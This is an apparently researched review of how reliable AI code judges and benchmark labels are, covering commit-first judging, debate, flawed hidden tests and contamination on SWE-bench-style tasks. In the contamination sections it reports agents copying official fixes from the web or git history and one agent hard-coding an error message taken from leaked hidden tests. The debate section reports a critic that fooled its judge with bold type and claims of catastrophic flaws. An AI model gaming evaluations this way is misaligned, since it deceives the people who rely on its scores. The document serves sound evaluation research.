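Code is more complicated because two correct programs rarely match word for word, so the judge can't just compare their text. On the LiveCodeBench problems, Zhou had the judge commit to a sketch of an algorithm before reviewing the 16 programs. This reduced Qwen3-8B's overrating from 38 points to 23 but increased Qwen3-1.7B's from 59 to 64. The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

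Gozel found the same difference between tasks. On interval merging, commit-first judging reduced the number of overrated programs from 90 and 93 in the two runs to zero in both, and all the final programs were correct. On duration parsing, it increased the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

| Task | Overrated programs, ordinary judging | Overrated programs, commit-first | Judge's recorded solution |
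|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Correct |
| Duration parsing | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Accepts malformed durations |

The judge's duration parser accepted strings that it should have rejected. A program that correctly rejects those strings looks wrong when compared with the judge's solution, so selection can push the writer toward the judge's mistake. In one run, the final programs averaged 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's solution, which Gozel takes as a sign that the search had settled on the judge's error. But the suite seems to have had only three tests, and a program that fails any one of them scores 0.667, so the match is weak evidence without knowing which test each program failed.

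Committing to a wrong answer can also make a judge falsely reject more solutions. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), an earlier paper on a similar method, describes how a judge confident in its own wrong answer penalizes answers that may be correct. The paper recommends the method mainly for judges that are good at the task.

Few people seem to use commit-first judging. Gozel examined 24 standard judge setups from eight popular evaluation frameworks and found none that required it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the proposed answer already in view. Zhou's judge had a false acceptance rate of 71.9% under similar instructions.

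### Testing the judge in advance

Since commit-first judging depends on the judge's own ability, Gozel suggests measuring that ability beforehand. The judge attempts each task a few times, and the experimenter scores the attempts with tests hidden from the judge. Twelve attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 15 pence.

| Judge | Interval merging solved | Duration parsing solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
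| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Haiku is the smaller and cheaper model, but it solved the interval task every time. It was also much harder to fool on that task, overrating only 4 of 96 programs under ordinary judging. A judge's general strength is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a particular task. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes much the same check on theoretical grounds, arguing from the premise that a judge without a reference answer must solve the task in order to grade it. The paper's theoretical model covers only tasks with a single right answer.

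The results only partly support Gozel's conclusion that this check predicted where commit-first judging would work. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, which suggested that commit-first judging would struggle there, yet it worked perfectly in both runs because Opus's recorded solution happened to be correct. If Opus really solves the task a third of the time, a judge that commits to one attempt will usually commit to a wrong one. Scoring the exact solution the judge will use would be more reliable than estimating the chance that it is correct from three other attempts.

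The check is also of limited use outside an experiment. It requires good hidden tests for the task, and anyone who has those can use them to grade the programs directly. The check is most useful if its results carry over to similar tasks without tests, but Gozel's results show that a judge can be good at one small Python task and bad at another.

The study covered four tasks with one writer and two judges from the same developer, and the main comparisons had two runs each. Gozel had set a rule for which tasks to include, found that it excluded all four, and ran them anyway. The paper discloses this, and also that Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The interval bug still clearly shows that a judge can find the exact line that is wrong and give it full marks.

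### When the writer is stronger than the judge

Commit-first judging helps least when the judge can't solve the task, which is the situation of most concern in scalable oversight. Zhang's results suggest that wrong programs also become harder to recognize as writers improve. In an exploratory test, judges read programs that had all passed a task's original tests, though some failed the larger suite. The table shows how often a judge would score a random good program above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing.

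| Judge | Programs by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | The judge's own programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The judges might have been biased toward their own work, so Zhang had them swap programs. The scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64, which suggests that stronger models' errors are hard to spot whichever model is judging. But the two sets contained different programs, and if some of the strong models' failures came from faulty tests, the judges were better than these scores indicate.

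A judge that can't solve the task might still recognize an error if someone points it out. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes experiments that used rewards from a model judge to train models to solve competition math problems. When the judge assessed each solution alone, its rewards kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. When a second model argued against each solution, accuracy reached a higher peak and then leveled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the true answers.

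The opponent also learned to exploit the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early experiments without a limit on the length of its visible arguments, it fooled the judge so often that the solver's accuracy collapsed. An experiment that trains a critic therefore needs hidden labels for the critic's claims as well as the writer's answers, or researchers may mistake a more persuasive critic for a more accurate one.

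## How often is the hidden test suite itself wrong?

Hidden labels can show whether a judge or critic was right only if the tests behind them are sound. A test suite can be too weak, so that wrong code passes, or too strict, so that correct code fails over a requirement that isn't in the task. Either fault gives a program the wrong label and distorts the judge's score.

Suppose one suite for the leap-year function tests only 2024 and 2023. Another tests every kind of year but also calls a helper function named `is_century`, which isn't in the task description.

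| Suite | Program | Label | A judge who accepts it | A judge who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | "Divisible by 4" | Correct | Gets credit for a mistake | Is right, but gets a false rejection |
| Too strict | Full rule, without the helper | Incorrect | Is right, but gets a false acceptance | Gets credit for a mistake |

A careful judge therefore appears to reject too much code when the tests are weak and to accept too much when they are strict. A suite can have both faults, and repairing one can cause the other. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies of how researchers check patches and warned that extra tests can expose missed errors but also reject valid alternatives.

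### Wrong patches that pass

Shen and colleagues used the strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-ABS* collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, all written by 30 leading agents. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%), including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's pass rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

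GPT-5 wrote the new tests in two stages. It first read the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, then wrote tests for lines that the fix affected but the original tests didn't run. Running a line doesn't check that its result is right, so in the second stage GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong versions of the fix. Three models voted on whether each version was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved like the original fix. If a version behaved differently but still passed the tests, GPT-5 wrote a test to catch it. If an equivalent version failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test. The second stage raised the number of tasks with a rejected patch from 198 to 251.

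An earlier project, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the measured rate of wrong passes depends heavily on how thoroughly someone looks for them. Harder tasks don't guarantee better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the strengthened tests lowered agents' pass rates by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

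The 19.8% does not measure only weak tests, because GPT-5 saw the developers' fix and could write tests that required its peculiarities. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found this problem in 53, and corrected the tests before counting. Leaving out rejections on those 53 tasks reduces the total to 1,683, or 15.2% of all the original patches. The project reports the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct patches rejected.

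Even the project's main example is debatable. One Django issue was a request to pass the password to the PostgreSQL database through an environment variable. Environment variables must contain text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped this conversion. They passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but failed a new test with a non-text password. The patches do have a flaw, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. A reviewer could reasonably call the original test too weak or the new one too strict.

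Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to avoid this problem by drawing requirements from the task description. An agent examines a patch that passed, looks for a requirement the patch might violate, and writes a test that must fail on the patch and pass on the developers' fix. A second agent then discards any test that checks something the description doesn't require.

This method found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) across five benchmarks. In one task, the official tests compared only the lengths of compressed snapshots, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's patch passed by truncating a valid compressed file, which corrupted it. In another task, a command had to write to a named file, but the description didn't make clear what to do if the name contained a colon. Yao and colleagues attributed that problem to the description and didn't count it against the patches.

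The 34.4% may be higher than the *SWE-ABS* figure because the benchmarks differ, or because the agent could tailor its tests to each patch. A model also made the final decision on what each description required. The audit covered only passing runs, so it could lower the overall pass rate (from 50.6% to 33.2%) but could not restore any correct patch that had failed.

### Correct patches that fail

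OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for unfair failures. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention.

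One task involves Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. Another task comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three separate issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

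These 138 tasks were unusually likely to have unfair tests because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks. If the reviewers were right, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have a serious flaw, despite the earlier screening for fairness.

The problem persists in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. When OpenAI audited it, automated checks flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. The faults included overly strict tests, tests that let incomplete fixes through, and task descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements.

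Strict tests are common in these benchmarks because the tests usually come from the same change as the developers' fix and only had to work with that fix. An agent may solve the problem differently. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' code and some changed a different place. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong either. Yao and colleagues note that researchers on an earlier project, PatchDiff, reviewed patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix and could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect. They couldn't decide about most of the rest.

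### Ninety Django patches and their labels

Shen and colleagues tested how much effort an AI reviewer needs to catch wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests. Their follow-up checks show how much the answer depends on how the patches are labeled. They used 60 Django patches that passed the original tests but failed the strengthened ones, plus 30 that passed both. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could not see the tests used for scoring.

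The table uses the corrected labels, with 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

| Judge | False acceptance, low effort | Medium | High | False rejection, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. The difference was statistically significant for Opus, in a preregistered analysis, and for Haiku, in an exploratory one. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, and at high effort it caught only one more wrong patch. Haiku at high effort came fairly close to Opus at medium effort for about 8% of the cost, though the sample was too small to show that they were equally good.

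Even the best setting accepted 45% of the patches labeled wrong. The judges may have missed real errors, or some of those patches may have been correct.

After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against seven written rules. Language models applied the rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the first author decided which proposed changes to accept. The team changed 11 labels (12%), even though Yu and colleagues had already inspected and repaired the strengthened tests.

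Eight labels changed from wrong to correct. In seven of these, the failing test enforced a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the other, the test was broken. The remaining three labels changed from correct to wrong because, for each, the researchers found an untested input that the developers' fix handled and the patch didn't.

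Shen and colleagues rechecked all the labels, although they already had the judges' verdicts. Rechecking only the labels that the judges disputed would have been unfair, because every change would have favored a judge. The corrections didn't change the results of the planned comparisons, but they did change which effort setting was best. Sonnet's balanced agreement was highest at low effort with the original labels (62.5%) and at high effort with the corrected ones (71.2%). For Opus, the best setting moved from medium to high.

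### The 32 patches that may not be wrong

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 decide whether the issue required the behavior that each failing test checked. It answered yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. The table shows how many patches in each group the judges accepted at low and high effort.

| Does the issue require the tested behavior? | Patches labeled wrong | Opus, low to high | Sonnet, low to high | Haiku, low to high |
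|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 5 to 2 |
| Unclear | 14 | 9 to 7 | 8 to 8 | 9 to 7 |
| No | 32 | 24 to 17 | 24 to 18 | 26 to 17 |
| No failing test (relabeled by hand) | 3 | 2 to 0 | 3 to 0 | 3 to 2 |

More than half of each model's improvement came from the 32 patches whose failing test may go beyond the issue. Without them, the false acceptance rate at high effort falls to 35% for Opus, 39% for Sonnet and 48% for Haiku. However, the benefit of high effort over low effort is no longer statistically significant for any model, and the data no longer show that medium effort is about as good as high for Opus. Part of the reason is that only 23 wrong patches remain in the sample.

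If all 32 patches are instead correct, Opus would have rejected 10 of 67 correct patches at low effort and 17 at high effort, raising its false rejection rate from 15% to 25%. Some of the apparent improvement in detection would then come from rejecting patches for lacking things the issue didn't require.

That assumption probably goes too far. The model that classified the patches was also one of the judges, and no person checked its classifications. It had access to the overall results, but not to the verdicts on individual patches. A patch can also be wrong without violating the issue as written, since bug reports rarely list every related case a good fix should handle. The earlier recheck had already removed the clearest examples of tests that required specific names and messages, so most of the remaining 32 probably involve real differences in behavior.

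The judges' explanations suggest that many disagreements were about which defects mattered rather than what the code did. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the judge described the tested defect and approved the patch anyway. In 18 of the 27 reviews marked wrong for rejecting a correct patch, the judge pointed to a real defect that the developers' own fix shares. Claude models classified these explanations too, and again no human checked the results.

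Faults in the software that runs the tests can also corrupt labels. A bug in Shen and colleagues' checking script made it miss failures that Django reported only at the end of its log, so they wrongly replaced three of the patches they had sampled. The judges later accepted those three patches in all 27 reviews. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping every test's outcome and the full logs so that people can catch such errors. They also describe an early study of automatic repairs to PHP, a programming language, in which the repaired program helped judge its own tests.

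The study covers one project and one family of models, and Opus had memorized many of the developers' fixes, so the absolute error rates may not apply to new code.

### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Label errors can be especially misleading in experiments that compare forms of assistance, because the errors may affect one form more than another. Elasky and colleagues make this argument about debate after working with both relatively reliable and very noisy labels.

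Their main experiment used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection with improved, model-written tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A puzzle answer is correct only if it exactly matches a hidden grid, so it needs no test suite. The researchers chose these datasets after finding that most alternatives were too easy or had noisy labels.

In each debate, the same strong model served as both the writer (here called the proposer) and the critic, and a weaker model gave its verdict after two rounds of arguments. Consultancy had no critic. No model had to defend a position it disagreed with. The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

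| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

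Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. The gpt-oss pairing met neither condition. When its judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The explanation is plausible but based on five pairings.

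The benefit also depends on how badly the judge does without a critic. In the first pairing, a simpler judge prompt reduced the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the 122B model as the judge reduced it to 3.3, and making both changes reduced it to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. In each case, consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same.

### When debaters and judge follow the description

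The noisy labels came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on the tasks, then had models read the transcripts alongside the task descriptions, tests and reference solutions. The models flagged problems in 646 tasks (57%), including several problems in some tasks.

| Problem | Count |
|---|---|
| Description has more than one reasonable reading | 552 |
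| Test crashes or expects something impossible | 358 |
| Test is too weak | 243 |
| Description contradicts itself or is inaccurate | 72 |
| Description gives away too much | 6 |

Of these 1,231 problems, 927 were serious enough to affect whether a program's label was right.

One task asked for a series of dates and said that the start and end dates were both included. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge followed the description and approved both programs, which then failed the test and counted as two false acceptances. The researchers reworded the description to match the test, so the odd requirement remained, but the description now stated it.

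Another task involved three files whose names all became "txt" after the program removed special characters. To pass the test, a program had to put three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. Both debaters gave the files different names, and the judge again approved programs that failed the test. A third task required the program to read a constant called `DATA`, which the test file never defined, so any program that followed the description crashed.

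A second review found more problems, mostly weak tests, in tasks that had at first seemed fair. The team revised 768 tasks, left 368 alone and removed 4 whose ambiguity they couldn't resolve. Reference solutions had to pass the revised tests. The process also found nine of ten problems that users had publicly reported, which suggests that it misses few. There is less evidence about false alarms, because the team compared the models' decisions with those of a stronger model on only five transcripts. The 57% is therefore a rough estimate.

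A faulty test can hurt debate more than consultancy because the critic has a reason to mention it. The critic may truthfully say that a program will fail the test, even when the program is right and the test is wrong. In these examples, however, the judges accepted good programs that failed the tests, and the labels count those acceptances as errors. Faulty tests can therefore lead to correct decisions being recorded as false acceptances, even if the critic never mentions the tests.

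### An earlier negative result

In February 2026, three months before that paper, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate. They used GPT-5-mini to write and argue for solutions, with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and repeated the experiment with two small Qwen models. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in 4 and did better in 1. The judge usually did just as well when it saw only the proposed solutions.

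The worst result came from coding tasks on which two GPT-5-mini proposers debated their solutions. The judge's false acceptance rate was 90% with debate, 39% with consultancy and 30% with no arguments. When both solutions were labeled wrong, its accuracy was 11% with debate and 62% with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges, who assumed that at least one of the two confident models must be right.

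In the May paper, Elasky and colleagues instead attribute the 90% to faulty tests and descriptions in the original BigCodeBench. But the February report says that the experiment used BigCodeBench+, a version its authors had already cleaned. Some faults may have survived this first cleaning, which began from a count of 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions. The later review found far more.

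Faulty tests can't explain all of the February results, because debate also struggled on ARC-AGI puzzles, which have no test suite. With the GPT-5 models and a single proposer, the judge was right 72.6% of the time under debate and 78.0% under consultancy. Debate had the higher accuracy, 80.1% to 75.0%, only when each speech was the best of four attempts. The May experiments used different models, tasks and measures of accuracy, so they don't show which change made debate more successful.

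In the February report, cleaning BigCodeBench raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points without any change to the judges, which suggests how large the effect of bad labels can be. Part of that increase could have come from having more programs labeled as correct, which favors a judge that tends to approve. Even so, the increase is larger than any gain from debate in the May paper.

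### Labels that need no test suite

Another way to get reliable labels is to break working code on purpose. OpenAI used this method in 2024 to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. People inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Elasky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that model critiques help people find errors, though the critiques can also include problems that don't exist.

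When experimenters insert a bug, they know where the error is, whereas a failed test often shows only that something went wrong. But inserted bugs may differ from the ones models produce. If a model leaves out the rule that most century years are not leap years, its leap-year function, comments and passing tests may all share that mistake. A bug added to a finished program is more likely to conflict with the code around it. The original program may also contain an error that nobody noticed, and a judge who rejects the program because of it will be counted as having made a false rejection.

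Guo and colleagues deleted part of a correct patch, which gives a result closer to the incomplete fixes that agents often submit. The experimenters know exactly what is missing, but the rest of the patch was written by someone who understood the whole problem, so it may contain clues that a real incomplete patch would lack. The experimenters also need to check that the missing part mattered, which may still require a test.

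Another approach is to ask what a function returns for a given input. Running the function gives the answer, whether or not it does what its author intended. The "divisible by 4" function returns "yes" for 1900, so "yes" is the correct answer here.

In two pilots, judges with no programming experience were given a function and two possible outputs, one real and one made up by GPT-4. They then questioned a single model or followed a debate between two. Each pilot had five judges, ten debates and ten consultations with a single model.

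The researchers abandoned the design mainly because the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, argued badly for wrong answers on easy problems and made too many mistakes on hard ones. The judges did so well with a single model that debate had little room to help. Stronger models might solve that problem, but the judge in such an experiment would still not have to decide what the code should do, which was the hardest part of the disputes over BigCodeBench and the Django patches.

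## What happens when the writer or the judge has seen the task before?

Even a perfect test suite can't show whether the writer solved the task or copied the solution. Contamination means that the writer or the judge had prior or improper access to the task, its solution or its tests. It can happen in training, when a model learns from text that includes the answer, or during the run, when an agent finds the answer online or in its workspace.

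The effect depends on what leaked and who saw it. The table uses the leap-year function again.

| What leaked | Effect on the writer | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | Already knows the problem, so the pass rate may rise a little | Knows what the program should do, but not whether it does it |
| The official fix, with its century rule | Can copy the rule, so the pass rate rises | Can compare the program with the fix, but may accept a near match |
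| The hidden tests, including the one for 1900 | Can special-case the tested years, so even a wrong program may pass | Can predict the label without looking for defects |

A task can also contain its own answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified issues that include the official fix, down to the files to change. Using that information is arguably fair, since it is part of the task, but a pass is then weak evidence that the writer can find a solution.

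### Looking up the fix during the run

Tasks in SWE-bench and its successors come from bugs that developers have already fixed in public, so an agent with internet access can often find the official fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. A model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without seeing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. It concluded that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful runs.

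In 57% of all runs, Opus found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history, which the version-control program Git stores alongside the code. Sometimes a clue in the environment prompted the search. One agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, but couldn't trigger the bug because the installed version of jq was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug, so it searched for the fix.

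Cursor then removed the project history and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's pass rate on the official tests fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The pass rate of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure doesn't mean that Opus needed to look up all those fixes. Successful runs with retrieval covered about 55% of the tasks, but the pass rate fell by only 14 percentage points when Opus could no longer look up the answers. If Opus still solved all the tasks it had originally solved without retrieval, it also solved roughly three quarters of the tasks it had solved with retrieval.

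In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar proportion while repairing the benchmark. A leading model had copied official fixes from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%).

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells a coding model and recommends private benchmarks like its own CursorBench. Jain also gives no error rate for the model that classified the runs. But the drop in scores doesn't depend on those classifications, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

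Retrieval can also change how models rank. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with open access and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0%. With access restricted, GPT-5.4 ranked higher, scoring 75.2% to Composer 2.5's 71.6%.

Retrieval has no standard correction because its frequency varies so much. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. Jain notes that agents tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping.

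### Fixes left in the project history

Even without internet access, a model can find a task's solution if the workspace contains the project's later history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro scores with and without that history, with the internet off in both cases. The table shows five of the 13 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Pass rate with later history | Pass rate without it | Tasks where the agent opened the exact fix and passed |
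|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | 0.2% |

The last column misses agents that found the fix some other way, such as by comparing versions of the code. It also includes tasks that the agent could have solved without help, which may be why GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by less than 5.3 points.

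Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points here but less than 1 in Cursor's experiment, even though Cursor removed the history and restricted the internet. The two experiments used different agent software and prompts, and the prompt can change the score a great deal. Qwen3.6 27B passed 51.4% of the tasks under its usual instructions and 66.8% when told to inspect the history before editing. Without the later history, it passed 49.7%.

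Reading the history is also normal practice for developers, especially when an old bug returns. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair such a bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the history for a related issue, found a change identical to the official fix and followed it almost line by line. It probably wasn't trying to cheat, but its success is weak evidence that it could have worked out the repair itself.

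A partial cleanup can leave many answers in the project history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used SWE-bench Multilingual containers whose setup code had removed later commit history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After a full cleanup, the pass rate fell by 8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 points for Kimi 2.6, and it did not rise for any of the eight models tested.

### Remembered fixes and leaked tests

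A model's training data may also have included the answer. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

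GPT-5.2 could know this without having seen the tests, because the information was in Django's public release notes. Training on ordinary documentation could therefore reveal what a hidden test required. Remembering the information helped because the test was too strict, and passes on such tasks can be better evidence of memory than of skill.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and the tests, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed the answer. OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce the official fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks.

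The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model has seen a task before. GPT-5.2 got a task ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. It reproduced the fix's exact condition, which also covers a missing password, a case the hint didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash got only a task ID and reproduced details of both the description and the fix.

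The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code that an Astropy fix had removed, but those lines were public before the fix, and the question described the behavior that the fix stopped. Opus 4.5 could have answered from memory of the old code alone.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models remember tasks from SWE-bench Verified. People revealed each issue to a model a little at a time, then checked whether the model supplied details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specific parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%.

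The 18% is stronger evidence than the 65%, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or described the right repair. Someone who knows Django well could sometimes do that without having seen the fix. But the 18% combines fixes with tests, so it doesn't show how often models remembered the tests.

Agents can also find hidden tests during a run. Jain describes one agent that found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the official fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests checked for. Hiding tests from the writer therefore prevents special-casing only if the writer can't find them elsewhere.

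### When the judge remembers the fix

Shen and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges in their study of 90 Django patches, remembered the official fixes. The model had no access to the internet or the fix during the reviews, so any knowledge of the fix came from training.

In the recall test, Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of an issue, with no code or tools, and asked it to write the official fix. The score is the share of the fix's changed lines that Opus reproduced, leaving out lines that already appeared in the issue. If a fix changed ten lines and the issue quoted two of them, reproducing six of the other eight would score 75%.

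Opus reproduced 67% of these lines overall and all of them for 38 of 67 issues. The researchers then compared its reviews of wrong patches for issues where it recalled the whole fix with those for issues where it recalled only part.

| Review effort | Wrong patches accepted, fix fully recalled | Wrong patches accepted, fix partly recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 of 28 (79%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Medium | 18 of 28 (64%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
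| High | 16 of 28 (57%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |

Models also read the 270 reviews and flagged 107 in which memory of the fix seemed to influence the verdict. Opus accepted wrong patches in 71% of the flagged reviews and 46% of the others, and rarely rejected correct patches in either group.

Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered and accepted patches that looked similar, without checking them properly against the issue. For example, a patch that skipped a necessary conversion might look like the official fix at a glance.

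The difference may also have nothing to do with memory, because some issues may be harder to review than others. Simple fixes may be easier to recall in full, and wrong patches for those issues may differ from the official fix only in small ways. Some patches counted as wrong may be correct, since the strengthened tests sometimes required things that the issue didn't mention.

The recall test may also count good guesses as memories. A skilled programmer could probably guess some short fixes exactly, although Shen and colleagues argue that a model can't derive the missing lines from the issue alone. Running the same test on issues newer than the model would show how many lines it can guess.

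The analysis is exploratory for several reasons. It was not one of the study's preregistered hypotheses, and the researchers tested recall only for Opus. They didn't control which fixes Opus remembered, so they can't separate the effect of memory from other differences between the issues. A second recall test put 9 of the 67 issues in a different group, which would have moved 7 of the 54 wrong patches in the table. Opus 5.5 also decided which reviews showed signs of memory, and no person checked its decisions.

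Some experiments give the judge the official fix on purpose. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, call this a common way to evaluate patches. Such an experiment measures how well the judge compares two patches, not how well it reviews new code. A judge that can search the web or read the project's later history may also find the official fix and compare the patch with it, without the experimenters knowing.

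Copying by the writer can also make a judge look better. Suppose the correct patches in an experiment come from Cursor's open runs, where 63% of the successful runs retrieved the fix. If a judge accepts all the copied fixes because it recognizes them, but rejects 20% of the other correct patches, its measured false rejection rate would be about 7%, compared with 20% on new tasks where the writer couldn't copy the fix.

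### Which remedies close which leaks

Some remedies prevent memory of the answer and others prevent retrieval, so an experiment may need several of them.

| Remedy | Answers learned in training | Answers found during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model | Prevents them until later models train on the tasks | Doesn't prevent them if the fix is public |
| Private code, fixes and tests | Prevents them while everything stays private | Prevents them if the workspace is also clean |
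| Private tests for a public fix | Protects only the tests | Protects only the tests |
| Sealed environment | Doesn't prevent them | Prevents most of them |
| Rewritten tasks | Makes them harder to use | Makes them harder to search for |

New tasks protect a judge only if they are newer than both the writer's and the judge's training data. A judge that is newer than the writer may have learned fixes that were unknown when the writer was trained. The protection also expires, so researchers have to keep finding new tasks.

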